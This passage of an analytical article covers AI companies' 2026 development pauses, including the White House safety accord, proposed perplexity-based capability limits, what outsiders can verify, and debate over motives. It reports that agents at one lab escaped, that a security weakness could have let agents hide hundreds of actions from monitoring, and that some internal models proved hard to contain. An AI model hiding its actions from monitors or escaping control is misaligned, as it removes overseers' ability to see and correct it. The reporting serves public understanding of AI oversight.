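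- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

Musk, Altman and the Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Their support did not commit them to anything specific. Ten days later, Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on the same day.

In the White House accord of 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia put part of this support in writing. They agreed that companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and report to an independent board committee. According to Mascellino, they also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed or capability. President Trump called it "morally binding", while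 Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Antitrust law may forbid competitors to agree among themselves to slow down, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

In his November essay, he therefore asks Congress to pass a law requiring risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. The law would also impose the waiting period and let the government block models that reach dangerous levels of capability without matching safeguards.

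The Next Web reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal on the same day. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Pachocki suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. The companies could agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards worked.

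Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes a model capable. For example, a model can become much better at hacking through practice without becoming better at predicting text. He also objected that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The companies had begun to discuss a limit but had not agreed on what to measure.

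### Which changes outsiders can confirm

Most of what the public knows about these pauses comes from the companies themselves:

| Step | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | Publicly visible, since no model of its class was on general sale for nine weeks |
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI's repairs to its internal security | OpenAI's own account for most flaws |
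| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic's own account |
| Outside access to Anthropic | Confirmed in part by METR, which reviewed internal data and interviewed staff |
| White House accord | Signed document, but no public audit results |

OpenAI would not say when its August slowdown had begun, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). In October, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

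A company could also present an ordinary gap between training runs as restraint. Sceptics raised this possibility about OpenAI in August, and a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) raised it about Anthropic, suggesting that the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and need its chips for the later stages anyway. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by comparing the original training schedule with what the company did.

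A model withheld from customers can still escape, as OpenAI's agents did, or speed up research on its successor. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that this would not make a model safe.

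### Objections from both sides

David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic in September to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies, or "an election-season psyop". Anthropic could afford mandatory audits more easily than a start-up could. But Amodei holds two positions that a company seeking protection would usually oppose: that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with AI rules should not shield a company from lawsuits.

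The companies made their September appeals less than two months before the midterm elections, which gave them a reason to seek favourable publicity. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) also pointed to the companies' need for capital. One of them, the former OpenAI team leader Sarah Shoker, said that talk of extinction distracted from present dangers such as military AI. Anthropic announced its delay after both the election and its stock market listing, so neither motive explains the delay well.

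Sacks and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argue that slowing down would let China catch up. Amodei partly agrees, and says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. He puts that lead at 6 to 12 months at most, so a six-week delay by every American company would use up 12% to 23% of it. Anthropic's delay alone uses up less, because its American rivals are still training.

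Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many more years, and that the United States should therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's standards far too low. He argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company leads others to copy its race towards superintelligence as well as its safety practices.

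### Safety concern, fear of regulation or a secure lead?

Concern about safety explains OpenAI's pauses best. Each pause followed a specific failure, and OpenAI is unlikely to have felt commercially secure when it was earning much less than Anthropic. Fear of regulation may have contributed. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate at the time of the first pause. The concern also came late, since OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the break-ins, according to a *New York Times* report that Basu cites.

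A secure lead better explains the Mythos case. Anthropic could hold back its strongest model because the company was well ahead in the ability that worried it and its other models were selling well. The danger was also real, so the lead may explain why Anthropic was able to act on its concern, rather than the concern itself.

Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain. Its technical lead was small, but waiting was less risky because it had just raised $81 billion and OpenAI had recently lost time to its own pauses. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that calls for new restrictions were also growing as power in Washington was about to shift. A company that expected regulation might slow down early to influence the rules.

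The motives would be easier to tell apart if a rival launched a clearly better model in January while Anthropic's safety work was still unfinished. Anthropic would then have to either extend its delay, at an obvious commercial disadvantage, or break its promise.
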